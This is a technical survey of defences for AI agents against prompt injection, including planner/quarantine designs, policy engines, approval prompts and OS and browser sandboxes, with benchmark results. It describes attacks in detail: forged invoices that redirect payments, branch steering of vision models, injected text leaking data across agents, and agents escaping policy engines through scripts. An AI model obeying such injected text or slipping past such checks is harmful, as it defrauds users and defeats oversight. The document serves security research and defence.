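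The planner's conversation has labels too. If the text of an untrusted email entered the conversation, every later proposal from the planner would also count as untrusted. FIDES avoids this by storing the text in a variable and showing the planner only the variable's name, while leaving trusted fields visible. The planner can pass the variable to a tool, have a quarantined model process it, or inspect it. Inspecting it puts the text in the conversation, which then becomes untrusted.

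A policy engine checks the labels before each tool call. One basic policy allows a consequential action, such as a payment, only if the call is trusted. Another lets data leave only if everyone who would receive it is allowed to read it.

FIDES can also limit how much untrusted information an inspection reveals. Suppose the user wants a calendar entry if any recent email asks for a meeting. The planner can query the quarantined model for a yes-or-no answer and inspect only that answer. An attacker might change it but couldn't fit an instruction into it, so a policy could reasonably let the planner continue. Costa and colleagues left this feature out of their AgentDojo tests because most of the tasks didn't need it.

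For confidentiality, they prove a property called explicit secrecy. Let d₁ and d₂ be two versions of the agent's data that differ only in their secrets, and let g be the combined effect of a sequence of steps. Writing =ₗ for "identical in everything public", the property requires:

if d₁ =ₗ d₂, then g(d₁) =ₗ g(d₂)

This property requires the same steps to have the same public results whatever the secrets are. It doesn't cover what an observer could learn from the choice of steps. If an agent emails an accountant only when the user's bank balance is low, the email reveals something about the balance whatever its text says.

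Costa and colleagues tested FIDES and an ordinary agent on AgentDojo, using GPT-4o and fixed attacks. Without policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against the ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. With policy checks, no attack succeeded against either. The checks therefore stop the attacks, and hiding untrusted data mainly lets the agent finish more tasks when the checks are on. The table shows the share of users' tasks completed when there was no attack.

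| AgentDojo suite | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with policy checks | FIDES with policy checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Team chat | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Across the four suites, the ordinary agent completed an average of 84% of tasks without policy checks and 42% with them, while FIDES completed 50%. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES's lead over the ordinary agent with checks grew from 8 to 16 percentage points. Both models are old, and current models would probably use the variables more reliably.

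Better models can't remove all of the loss, because in many of the banking tasks the user asks the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. Reading the file makes the conversation untrusted, so the policy blocks the payment, as its designers intended. CaMeL can't complete such tasks either, because its planner would have to read the file to write the plan.

Costa and colleagues also gave FIDES accurate labels in their tests, marking a field as untrusted if any of AgentDojo's attacks used it. A company deploying FIDES would not have a list of the fields that attacks use, and an attacker could exploit any field the company wrongly labelled as trusted.

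### CaMeL-NOVA: planning for a screen

CaMeL and FIDES were built for typed tool calls. On a desktop, the planner doesn't know whether a browser is already open, where a button is or whether a cookie banner covers the page. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted CaMeL to these conditions. In their version, CaMeL-NOVA, the planner writes a complete program with a branch for each situation it can anticipate. Most parts of the program follow the same three steps:

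1. **Observe.** A quarantined vision model describes the screen, or code reads the text of the page.
2. **Verify.** A quarantined language model compares this description with a condition in the plan, such as "a cookie banner is visible". The interpreter uses the verdict to choose a branch.
3. **Act.** The vision model finds the element named in the plan and returns its coordinates, and the interpreter clicks or types there.

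For the invoice, the plan might contain one branch for the bank's login page and another for its payment form. The planner receives no information about which of the two appeared.

Foerster and colleagues tested this on OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in desktop programs such as Chrome and LibreOffice. They compared the plans with CaMeL's plans for AgentDojo and with OSWorld plans written without the three-step method.

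| Average per plan | AgentDojo | OSWorld, basic CaMeL | OSWorld, CaMeL-NOVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 51.8 | 71.6 | 213.3 |
| Tool calls | 4.9 | 19.8 | 41.1 |
| Branches | 3.7 | 11.3 | 39.7 |

About half of the steps in a CaMeL-NOVA plan are fallbacks that don't run on a given attempt, but they are worth including. CaMeL-NOVA solved 58.3% of 60 tasks within three attempts, while basic CaMeL solved 18.3%. The choice of planner mattered much more than the choice of vision model. GPT-5's plans solved 12 of 17 tasks and Grok-4's solved 10, while none of the other seven planners solved more than 6.

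Planning once also uses far fewer tokens and costs much less than planning at every step. On the same 17 tasks, CaMeL-NOVA used 1.88 times as many tokens as the undefended agent, while a FIDES version used 29.6 times as many because it sent the planner the full history at each step. Charges for commercial models were $5.40 for CaMeL-NOVA and $76.07 for the FIDES version. These totals allow the defended agents up to five attempts per task. Within five attempts, CaMeL-NOVA solved 65.0% of the 60 tasks and the FIDES version solved 66.7%, so the extra expense brought little improvement.

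### Reading the OSWorld results

Foerster and colleagues report that CaMeL-NOVA improves the performance of small open models by up to 19% and retains up to 57% of the performance of frontier models. Both figures compare several attempts by the defended agent with a single attempt by the undefended one.

The 19% is the relative improvement for UI-TARS, a small open vision model that scored 24.4% on its own in one attempt and 29.0% as part of CaMeL-NOVA within three. Both scores include 30 tasks that OSWorld can't check automatically and counts as successes. On the other 339 tasks, with one attempt each, UI-TARS alone solved 60 (17.7%) and CaMeL-NOVA solved 51 (15.0%). The defence therefore reduced the number of solved tasks by 15%, even though CaMeL-NOVA used a much stronger model for planning.

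The 57% refers to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Without a defence, Claude solved 109 of the 339 tasks in one attempt. Foerster and colleagues then gave only those 109 tasks to CaMeL-NOVA, with Claude as the vision model. CaMeL-NOVA solved 31 of them (28.4%) on the first attempt and 62 (56.9%) within five. To save time and money, they also limited the undefended agent to 15 steps per task, which held Claude's score to 37.7%, compared with a published 58.1% at 50 steps. The tasks Claude solves only with more steps are probably longer and harder to plan for, so CaMeL-NOVA might retain a smaller share of Claude's full performance.

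Success within five attempts is useful only if something can recognise which attempt worked and the failed attempts do no damage. For example, letting an agent try five times to pay an invoice is unsafe because it might pay more than once.

Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026) make a fairer comparison, with newer models, in *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*. They tested COBRA, a successor to CaMeL-NOVA, on 361 desktop tasks and allowed every agent five attempts. Claude Sonnet 5 solved 51.0% as an ordinary agent and 38.8% when it filled both roles in COBRA. For Kimi K2.5, the rates were 42.1% and 25.5%.

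### Branch steering

A plan with 40 branches gives an attacker many chances for branch steering, a term Foerster and colleagues introduced. The quarantined models' answers determine which branch runs, so a false observation, like the forged delivery note, can make the agent run a harmful branch that the planner wrote for a different situation. The attacker can also make the vision model return the wrong screen coordinates, so that a routine click takes the agent to a malicious website.

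The harm this can do depends on the plan. Diverting the agent to another website takes only one false answer, because most browsing plans contain routine clicks. Foerster and colleagues argue that stealing money is much harder, because the plan must already include a payment, the agent must be logged in, and the attacker must corrupt at least two answers consistently, such as the recipient and the position of the confirm button. But case B needs only one false value, because the attacker wants the agent to press the real confirm button and the rest of the plan can run correctly.

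Foerster and colleagues ran CaMeL-NOVA without policies, because policies are hard to apply to bare clicks, and tried two redundancy checks. One compared the vision model's answer with the page's structure. The other added an independent model that also examined the screenshot.

The page-structure check raised an alarm in six of ten attack runs, and the two-model check did so in five of ten against a more advanced attack. They also raised false alarms on four and three of 17 harmless tasks, respectively, nearly always because they misclassified a genuine cookie banner as fake. The structure of a page is poor evidence when the attacker can write part of the page. A second model has the same difficulty as the first in telling whether something on the screen is genuine, and making it stricter disrupts more legitimate tasks. An altered image got past both checks by making the vision model's wrong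 answer look reasonable.

Zingrillo and colleagues then built STEER-Bench, a benchmark for these attacks. In the 74 attack configurations that they could run on all the agents, attacks succeeded 90.5% of the time against an ordinary agent and 87.8% of the time against CaMeL-NOVA. When the attack changed only the value in a field, as in case B, the rate was 96% for both. Planning in advance gave almost no protection here, though control-flow integrity was never meant to stop most of these attacks. However, CaMeL-NOVA blocked all 51 injection attacks taken from OS-Harm.

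A small group of STEER-Bench attacks tries to cause an action outside the plan, which the guarantee seems to rule out, yet 89% of these attacks succeeded against CaMeL-NOVA. This is probably because the plan specifies that the agent will click, but not where. A quarantined model supplies the coordinates, so a click that follows the plan can still have an unintended effect.

COBRA checks what a click causes. When the planner writes the program, it also sets limits for each branch, such as which websites the agent may contact and which values it may send. Separate software then compares each outgoing web request or tool call with the limits for the current branch. None of the 199 attack runs on the full benchmark succeeded, and COBRA wrongly blocked 4 of 138 harmless runs.

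These limits have gaps. To check individual operations, COBRA needs an approved description of what each website can do. Without one, it can restrict only which sites the agent contacts, and in a test based on WASP, all 14 attacks that stayed on the permitted site succeeded. The planner can also set the wrong limits. Zingrillo and colleagues checked 30 cases by hand and found one set of limits that was too strict and one that was too loose. The checks also can't establish whether a branch's condition is true, so COBRA is supposed to ask the user when only untrusted content could answer that.

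### Passing text between agents

Control-flow integrity can also fail when agents work together, even if each runs CaMeL. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' example, a user asks a coordinating agent to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. A second agent fetches the applicants' records from a database. The coordinator has a quarantined model summarise the records, then includes the summary in its request to a third agent, which sends messages.

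The third agent treated the coordinator as its user, so its planner read the whole request, including the summary. An instruction planted in the database reached that planner, and the agent emailed the applicants' data to an outsider. Every agent followed its own plan, but the third agent based its plan on the attacker's text.

Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending instructions and untrusted values through separate channels, so that the receiving planner reads only the instructions. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent ran it independently and 0.0% with the separate channels. Despite the 0.2% rate, running CaMeL independently in each agent did not guarantee control-flow integrity for the group.

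### The two invoices

CaMeL's design rules out case A. The plan is to read an email, extract the payment details and make a payment. No step sends the user's files, and the instruction to send them reaches only a model without tools. Rewording the email or sending it to a thousand inboxes doesn't help the attacker, though either could eventually work against a model trained to resist such instructions.

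FIDES stops case A with its policies. If the planner inspects the email, the conversation becomes untrusted, and the policy blocks the file transfer. CaMeL-NOVA gives a slightly weaker assurance than CaMeL because an attacker might misdirect a click. But stealing files would normally take several steps, such as choosing the files and attaching them to a message, and a plan for paying an invoice doesn't include those steps.

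In case B, the planned steps are what the attacker needs. CaMeL without policies would extract the thief's account number and pay it. FIDES would do the same if its policy required only that the decision to pay came from a trusted context. The policies in FIDES's AgentDojo tests didn't check tool arguments, so the lack of successful attacks in those tests doesn't show that FIDES would stop case B.

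Both systems can enforce a stricter rule. In an example from Costa and colleagues, a message's recipient must come from a trusted context, but its text may come from the web. A rule requiring the invoice's account number to come from the user or the company's supplier records would stop case B, and the amount and due date could still come from the email.

Like SPILLWAY's check, it would also stop the agent from paying a genuine new supplier without the user's help. Zingrillo and colleagues tested COBRA on 11 tasks that lacked a critical value of this kind, and it asked the user for the value every time. When a simulated user supplied it, the agent finished 10 of the 11 tasks in runs with no attack, and no attacks succeeded in the other runs. When the user instead told the agent to use the value on file, it stopped without finishing any of the tasks. A busy user might copy the account number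 from the email, and COBRA would then trust the number and let the agent pay the thief.

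## Policy engines inside the agent's runtime

CaMeL, FIDES and COBRA can stop a forged account number only if someone has written a rule about account numbers. A policy engine can apply such rules without a complete plan, so developers can add the engine to an agent that chooses its steps as it goes.

### One payment through an engine

Suppose the agent has read the emailed invoice and the model replies with a call to a payment tool. Most policy engines handle the call in much the same way.

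First, the runtime passes the call to the engine instead of running it. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to arrange this. A developer can build the engine into the agent's code, or a user can route the agent's traffic through a separate proxy. The proxy requires no change to the agent, but it misses any tools built into the agent.

The engine then converts the call into a standard record, because the payment tool may be named `pay` in one runtime and `send_money` in another. *AIRGuard* (Qin, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes an engine that records the kind of action, its target, its expected effect and the content that most directly prompted it. For the invoice, these would be a payment, the account number, the money leaving the company and the email.

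Bare clicks are a problem at this step because the engine can't determine a click's target or effect from its coordinates alone. Progent doesn't cover graphical interfaces, though Shi and colleagues suggest that future rules could confine clicks to certain regions of the screen.

Next, the engine adds context. AIRGuard records who granted each permission, which targets it covers and when it expires. A web page or tool result can't grant a permission, however official it sounds. AIRGuard also keeps a history of earlier actions, so it can treat a network request as riskier if the agent has just read a password.

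The engine now compares the record with its rules. Progent checks the rules that forbid an action before those that allow it, and blocks the action if no rule matches. Ordinary code makes this comparison, so an injected instruction can't change how the rules are applied. The comparison is also fast. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) reports that its prototype decides in under 10 milliseconds, and denies the action if the engine crashes or takes too long.

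Finally, the engine returns allow, deny or ask. After a denial, Progent normally sends the model an explanation and tells it to try other tools or arguments, so that one blocked call doesn't end the task. Some designs have more verdicts. AIRGuard can run a suspicious script in a sandbox, and *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026) proposes that an engine should also be able to modify an action or defer it until more information arrives. Joshi and colleagues attach duties to permissions. For example, their engine can let an agent install software on condition that the agent notifies the head of security by a deadline, and it raises an alarm if the notice doesn't arrive in time.

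### A rule for the invoice

A company could give its invoice agent this short policy:

```
allow  read_email(any)
allow  pay(account, amount)  if account is in supplier_accounts
                             and amount is below 2,000
deny   everything else
```

In case A, the email causes the model to try to send files to a stranger. The engine blocks this because no rule allows it. In case B, the model tries to make a payment to the thief's account. The engine blocks the payment because the account isn't in `supplier_accounts`, even though nothing about the email or the action looks suspicious.

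In case B, only the list stops the payment. If the engine checked only the limit of 2,000, it would approve the thief's invoice. The agent must not be able to change the list, because an injected instruction could otherwise make it add the thief as a supplier and then pay. The company would probably want the engine to ask a human about unlisted accounts, so that the agent can still pay new suppliers.

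The policy has other weaknesses. It checks one payment at a time, so it would allow twenty payments of 1,900 to the same supplier. A dishonest supplier on the list could also send an inflated invoice and collect the money, as long as the amount stayed below the limit.

### Rules that change during the task

A company can write such a policy for one routine task, but a general-purpose agent gets a different task with each request. Progent therefore combines two sets of rules. People write general rules that apply to every task, and a language model writes rules for the current task. The task rules can't permit anything that the general rules forbid.

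The model writes its first rules from the user's request, before the agent has read anything untrusted. In Shi and colleagues' example, the user asks the agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has emailed. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The list includes posting a summary of recent emails on Slack, so the model proposes adding tools to read email and post messages. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the model narrows the rule so that messages can go only to the user.

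These updates are risky because they draw on text that an attacker may have written. One of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, and the model might respond by proposing a rule that allows it. Progent therefore has a solver, a program that settles questions of formal logic, compare the old and new policies. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, a new policy P′ takes effect automatically only when:

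A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

Any other update needs approval. An injection therefore cannot widen the agent's permissions unless a person or a setting approves the change. Only 6% of updates in the AgentDojo tests would have needed approval.

Progent cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0% with GPT-4o, and the agent completed about as many tasks as before. In this test, Shi and colleagues automatically approved every policy update to imitate a careless user. The solver's check therefore blocked nothing, and the reduction came from the rules the model wrote. The model's initial rules alone reduced the rate to 2.5%. When a human reviewed the initial policy and every proposed expansion, no attack succeeded.

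*DRIFT* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) generates all the task's rules from the user's request. A language model writes the sequence of tool calls it expects and a checklist for their arguments. If the user asks for a flight from Paris to London, an injected booking from London to New York fails the checklist, even though the agent is using the expected tool.

When the agent departs from the sequence, DRIFT lets it read data freely. If the unexpected call would change data or contact someone else, a second model judges whether it fits the user's request. If it doesn't, DRIFT checks with the user. Another component removes conflicting instructions from tool results before the results enter the agent's memory. Li and colleagues added these parts one at a time to an agent based on GPT-4o-mini and ran each version on AgentDojo.

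| Version | Tasks completed without attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 63.6% | 30.7% |
| Fixed rules from the request | 43.2% | 2.1% |
| Rules that can change | 58.5% | 5.4% |
| Rules that can change, plus cleaned memory | 57.3% | 1.4% |

Fixed rules stopped most attacks but also prevented the agent from completing about a third of the tasks it could otherwise complete. They did particularly badly on tasks with three or more tool calls, where the agent was more likely to need a step that nobody had foreseen. Letting the rules change recovered most of the loss. A real deployment might recover more, because the test treated every question to the user as a refusal.

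AgentDojo's tasks are short, though. On AgentDyn, a benchmark of open-ended tasks, Li and colleagues found that every defence they tried performed poorly. DRIFT had the best balance of security and utility, and CaMeL completed no tasks.

DRIFT's checklist probably wouldn't stop case B. The user asks the agent to pay the invoice in the email, so the checklist can require the account number to come from that email but can't specify the number itself. The thief's number comes from the email, so it meets the requirement.

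### Rules about what happened earlier

Whether an action is safe can depend on what led to it. Emailing a report to a customer may be fine if the report came from public data, but not if the agent has just combined an untrusted document with a secret file. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, built an engine called FORGE that can apply such rules. It maintains a graph of messages, tool calls and results, with a link from each event to the later events it may have influenced. People write the rules in Datalog, a language for logical queries. In plain words, one of them looks like this:

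```
deny  send(message)  if the recipient is outside the company
                     and the message depends on untrusted text
                     and the message depends on sensitive data
```

"Depends" includes indirect dependence through any number of steps, including steps by other agents. In case A, this rule would block the transfer even if the user's policy normally allowed the agent to email files, because the outgoing message depends on both the attacker's email and the user's files.

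The graph conservatively records possible influence. FORGE treats everything the model writes as dependent on all the messages in its input, since nobody can tell which of them affected the output. A broad rule can therefore block a lot of legitimate work after the agent has read one untrusted page.

Palumbo and colleagues measured this by running two policies on AgentDojo's ordinary GPT-4o agent. The FIDES policy blocks consequential actions once untrusted text has entered the conversation. Their own policy checks whether the user asked for this kind of action and whether its target came from an acceptable source. All the agents in the table also received a reminder of the user's request after each batch of tool results.

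| Defence | Tasks completed without attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Reminder only | 83.7% | 14.1% |
| A model selects the permitted tools | 73.4% | 3.1% |
| FORGE with the FIDES policy | 33.2% | 0.6% |
| FORGE with its own policy | 62.5% | 0.9% |

The last two rows use the same engine, so the difference of 29 percentage points comes from the rules. More precise rules nearly doubled the number of completed tasks with little loss of security. With FORGE's own policy, the agent still completed about a quarter fewer tasks than with the reminder alone. Restricting the agent to a list of tools caused half that loss but let through about three times as many attacks.

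Enforcement can increase utility as well as reduce it. Palumbo and colleagues also translated an airline's customer-service rules into Datalog and tested three models on simulated customers. The models completed 74.7% of tasks when they had the rules only in their prompts and 81.5% when FORGE also enforced them. When an agent tries to cancel a ticket it shouldn't, a denial with an explanation gives it a chance to recover. GPT-5.2 gained the most, while Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly worse with enforcement.

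### Limits on use, and what a proof covers

The invoice policy would also allow the agent to pay the same bill twice. *Agenra* (Ammanaghatta Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) addresses this with permissions that run out. A policy can allow one payment, to the account that a designated directory returns. Agenra deducts the payment from the quota before the tool runs and doesn't restore the quota if the tool fails. This is sensible for payments, because a request that appears to have timed out may have gone through.

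When permissions run out after use, widening one can unexpectedly block an action that the policy used to allow. Suppose an agent has a single-use permission to pay supplier X, followed by another to pay supplier Y, and somebody widens the first to cover either supplier. Agenra always uses the first permission that fits, so if the agent pays Y first, it uses up the widened permission and can no longer pay X. It could also pay Y twice, which the old policy prevented.

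Agenra can check for the first of these problems before a company changes its rules. Its core runs in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify mathematical proofs. Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues tested it on 51 policy changes they wrote themselves. It certified all 21 changes that kept existing workflows intact and none of the 30 that broke a workflow.

A policy change can keep every workflow intact and still be unsafe. Raising a quota from one payment to two, for example, preserves everything the agent could already do but also permits a second payment. The proofs also cover only part of the system. The tools and the Python code that translates policies and passes calls to the core must work correctly too. If an attacker changes the supplier directory, Agenra will enforce payment to the wrong account.

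### The same policy as a prompt and as code

A developer could put the rules in the model's instructions instead of using a policy engine. Qin and colleagues tested this with AIRGuard's policy and a GPT-5.4-mini agent on 150 tasks in areas such as finance, law and software. A third were harmless, and the rest contained attacks.

| Setting | Attack success rate | Harmless tasks completed | Harmless tasks with clear over-blocking |
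|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 22% | 86% | 0% |
| Policy in the prompt | 17% | 86% | 0% |
| Policy enforced by the runtime | 4% | 75% | 6% |

The prompt stopped fewer than a quarter of the attacks that had succeeded without it, while enforcement stopped about four-fifths. This is good evidence that a model can't be relied on to restrict its own actions, though a stronger model might follow the prompt better.

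Enforcement also lowered the task completion rate by 11 percentage points. A language model acting as judge flagged clear over-blocking, such as refusing a legitimate request, in only 6% of harmless tasks. The over-blocking figure therefore understates how many tasks users lose, because it leaves out those that fail less obviously.

The trade-off between security and usefulness varied by model. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, AIRGuard reduced the attack success rate from an already low 7% to 1%, but the share of harmless tasks completed fell from 90% to 72%, a large loss for six percentage points of protection. The trade-off was much better on a second benchmark, where attacks arrive through add-on skills and helper scripts. The attack success rate against the same model fell from 36.3% to 5.5%, and the share of harmless tasks completed fell from 88% to 84%.

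### Asking a human

When the rules don't settle a case, the engine can refer it to a person, who can supply information the engine lacks, such as whether the company really has a new supplier. In case B, though, this helps only if the person checks with the supplier instead of relying on the email.

People also stop reading prompts when they see too many of them. Anthropic reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that users approve 97% of the permission prompts in its programming agent. That figure alone doesn't show carelessness, since most of the commands are probably safe. Hyrax, a software blog, describes a more direct test by Anthropic, in which testers reviewed a mix of commands and caught 143 of the 1,053 dangerous ones, or 13.6%. The rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

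An automated classifier caught 89% of the same dangerous commands, and its performance didn't decline over the session. Anthropic has since made automated review the default on several of its plans. The company has a commercial interest in the result, because agents get more work done when they don't stop for approval. The comparison with tired humans is still hard to dismiss, but a classifier that misses 11% of dangerous commands is a weak last line of defence.

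Reports from ordinary use support this. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that failures of user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt didn't give the user enough information (some reports involved both problems). For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the file contains to run.

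Designers have tried to ask users fewer and better questions. Progent asks only when an update would widen the agent's permissions. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes products that ask the user to approve a whole plan instead of each step. Hyrax reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of individual prompts. This suggests that people read plans more carefully, although they may reject many for reasons unrelated to safety.

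*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) recommends reusing an approval for later calls that fall within the same decision. This saves effort but could let an attacker change the details. Agenra is stricter and ties each approval to one exact call, so the approval no longer applies if the agent later changes the recipient or the text.

For the invoice, a useful approval prompt would show that the account is missing from the supplier records and differs from the one the company paid last time. An engine with access to those records could easily add both facts. The engine would also have to protect the prompt from other software that could click "approve", as browser extensions have already done.

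### Missing rules

A policy engine enforces its rules even when they are wrong. In an example from Agenra, an agent should send Alice the public parts of a private report. The first policy required the message to contain only public data, which would also have let the agent send Alice unrelated public text, including text written by an attacker. An added rule required the message to come from the tool that prepares the public version. Even then, an attacker's text could pass if the agent ran it through that tool first.

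The usual protection against forgotten cases is to block every action that no rule allows. A missing permission then causes inconvenience rather than a breach, but this default doesn't help when an existing permission is too broad. Joshi and colleagues reduce the number of rules people need to write by attaching rules to categories. For example, a ban on reading protected health information covers a new type of hospital record once someone assigns it to that category.

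The rules an engine enforces can also differ from what was intended. Palumbo and colleagues use a language model to translate written policies into Datalog, but warn that it may omit a condition or invent one. They recommend checking that every requirement has a corresponding rule, and vice versa. Zhou and Zhang describe a similar problem later in the process. For example, a user allows the agent to send one summary to Alice, and the system records this correctly but then issues the agent a general permission to send mail. The mail service would deliver the summary to Bob even though it checks that permission correctly.

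Some attacks never produce an action for a rule to catch, such as an injected instruction to recommend a particular hotel in the agent's final answer. Progent excludes these attacks from its scope. DRIFT tries to remove the instruction from memory, which is an input-side defence. On AgentDojo, FORGE's attack success rate was 0.2% after Palumbo and colleagues discounted attacks whose harmful calls it had blocked, and the remaining successful attacks all affected what the agent told the user.

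### Judges that read the attacker's text

When rules adapt to the task, another language model often decides when to change them. If that model reads the same poisoned email as the agent, the email may fool both. DRIFT's results are consistent with this, since more attacks succeeded once a model could revise the rules, and fewer once DRIFT also cleaned the agent's memory.

Li and colleagues also tried attacks on the cleaning component itself, such as text stating that there was nothing to remove. These raised the success rate only to about 2%. But they wrote one of the two attacks by hand and developed the other on a few sample cases, so a determined attacker would probably do better.

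Progent limits the damage by hiding the tool result from the model while the model decides whether the rules need an update. The model reads the result only if it has to write an update, which the solver then checks. In AIRGuard, the risk assessment can make a verdict stricter but can't allow an action that the user's permissions don't cover. If the assessment is fooled, AIRGuard can still let through a harmful action within those permissions. Most of its remaining failures with two GPT models in the skills benchmark occurred because it didn't recognise the decisive action as dangerous.

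*APEX* (2026) uses a model to turn the user's request into a contract before the agent reads anything untrusted. The contract lists the permitted actions and where each argument may come from. If the agent proposes an action the contract doesn't allow, APEX can repair the proposal, start again with a fresh agent or stop, but it never changes the contract. It also replaces some untrusted content with unique markers. If a marker appears in a proposed action, the agent has used information that the task didn't call for.

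No attack succeeded against APEX on five of six benchmarks, and 0.56% of attacks succeeded on the sixth. APEX is not designed to prevent harm that the user's own request allows. If the user asks the agent to pay whatever account is listed on an invoice, the contract will presumably accept an attacker's account number.

### Sharing a machine with the agent

All of this assumes that the agent can't alter the engine. That is hard to ensure when they run on the same machine, and harder when they share a process. Agenra keeps its policy separate from the agent by controlling which Python objects the agent receives. Its designers acknowledge that this doesn't isolate arbitrary Python code, so an agent that could run its own code in that process might bypass the proved core.

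FORGE's guarantee likewise excludes any policy that lets the agent modify the rules or the engine's state. It also covers only the channels that FORGE monitors. A program that the agent writes and runs could open a network connection without making a tool call that the engine would monitor. AIRGuard has the same limitation with code that runs outside its guard.

Careful rules can close some of these routes. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a system in which agents help scientists run computing jobs. An agent may edit files in the user's project without asking, but needs approval to write anywhere else in the home directory, because a change to the agent's settings or to a file that runs at login could alter its permissions. This works only if every write goes through the permission check. If the agent runs a script that makes the change, the prompt may show only the script's name. Preventing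 that requires a control that the script can't avoid, such as one in the operating system, or an engine that the agent's machine can't modify.

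## Enforcement in the operating system and the browser

A script can take actions that a policy engine in the agent's runtime never checks, but it can't open a file or a network connection without going through the operating system. The browser is a similar chokepoint for actions on websites, because a click on "pay" has no effect until the browser sends a request to the bank.

Checks in the operating system or browser could help with two weaknesses of runtime engines. First, a rule can restrict a named action such as `send_email`, but it's of little use against `click(412, 230)`, because the coordinates don't show what the click will do. Second, blocking one route to a site doesn't help much if the agent can take another. In *CELLMATE* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025), an agent barred from navigating directly to Hacker News could still get there by searching on DuckDuckGo and clicking the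 result.

The other weakness is that a permitted command can have hidden effects. In *AgentSentinel*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked an agent to view a file with an unfamiliar program called `task`. The agent proposed `task head -n 1 /tmp/test1`, which looks like a request for the file's first line. But `task` was a script that executed each of its arguments, so it would have run any malicious code in the file.

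### Ordinary sandboxes

The usual starting point is a sandbox, which confines the agent and every program it starts to certain files and network addresses. Linux has several mechanisms for this, including seccomp, AppArmor and Landlock. A company could limit its invoice agent to one working folder and connections to the mail server and the bank. In case A, an upload to the stranger's server would then fail even if the agent hid it inside a script.

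Sandbox rules are coarse, though. In *ActPlane*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined the instruction files for coding agents in 64 popular software projects and found 1,361 rules. Only 29% concerned a single system event, such as pushing code to the main branch. Another 16% depended on earlier events ("run tests before committing"), 38% on what a file contains, and 17% on matters such as reasoning or style that leave no trace in the operating system. Many of the rules also used phrases like "the full test suite", which someone must translate into a specific command before the operating system can enforce the rule.

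*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) illustrates why a sandbox needs to track an agent's earlier actions. An agent uploads a harmless report to an outside server, copies a confidential inventory over the report, and runs the same upload command again. Because the two commands are identical, a sandbox that keeps no history must either allow both or block both.

### From a click to a function

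Checking an action in a graphical interface requires knowing what a click will do. *Secure and Efficient Access Control Framework for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes CSAgent, a system service built for this. Before anyone uses the application, a language model reads its source code to find what runs when each button is pressed, and ordinary program analysis traces what that code goes on to do. The model then writes separate rules for each function and each purpose a user might have. If the user wants to clear out temporary files, for example, the agent may delete only old files in temporary folders. If the user wants to delete a particular file, the agent may delete it only if the user has named it.

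While the agent is planning, a language model infers the user's purpose from the request. When the agent proposes a click, CSAgent uses the structure of the current screen to find the element at the click's coordinates, looks up the element's function and applies the rule for the user's purpose.

Progent and DRIFT have a model write rules during each task, whereas CSAgent's developers can review their rules once and correct them for every user. This is an advantage because models don't write the same rules each time. When Gong and colleagues repeatedly had a model write rules for the same functions, the similarity between versions averaged only about 0.76, even at the setting meant to minimise randomness.

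On AgentDojo, CSAgent cut the attack success rate from 47.2% to 2.0%. The agent also completed fewer of the users' tasks under attack (35.5%, down from 53.8%), largely because CSAgent treated email and web content as untrusted and blocked actions that depended on it. The test ended a task at the first failed check, but a real user could have approved the blocked action. The headline figure for added delay is 6.83%, but the delay ranged from under 5% on the command-line and Android benchmarks to 48.5% on AgentDojo.

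AgentDojo uses typed calls, so these results provide little evidence about clicks. On the Android benchmark, Gong and colleagues paired user requests with actions that didn't match them, and CSAgent let through only 1.2% of those actions, but nobody was attacking the agent. CSAgent also needs the application's source code, which a company is unlikely to have for its bank's app.

### From a click to a web request

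On a website, a check can examine web requests instead of the screen. Any change to the user's data reaches the site as a request, whatever the agent clicks, and requests are much easier to interpret than clicks. On GitLab, for instance, a particular kind of request to an address ending in `ssh_keys` adds a login key to the account.

CELLMATE is a browser extension that intercepts these requests. It relies on each site's developers to publish an "agent sitemap", which matches requests to named actions such as `ViewCart` and `PlaceOrder`. The developers or another trusted party also writes policies to choose from. A language model picks the narrowest set of policies that fits the user's request, without reading any web content, and the user confirms the choice. The permissions then stay fixed until the user changes them.

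Suppose the user asks the agent to buy a coffee maker on Amazon for at most $50. CELLMATE would allow `PlaceOrder` only if the total on the checkout page is within that limit. An optional counter can stop the agent from placing two orders of $49 each.

To test enforcement, Meng and colleagues wrote 12 scripts that directly attempted WASP's attacker goals on GitLab, as though an attacker had taken complete control of the agent. The policy allowed the agent only to read and write issues, and CELLMATE blocked all 12 attacks. This is good evidence that the extension enforces its policies, but every attack needed an action that the policy forbade. The test did not include WASP's Reddit attacks, which mostly use ordinary comments for phishing or harassment.

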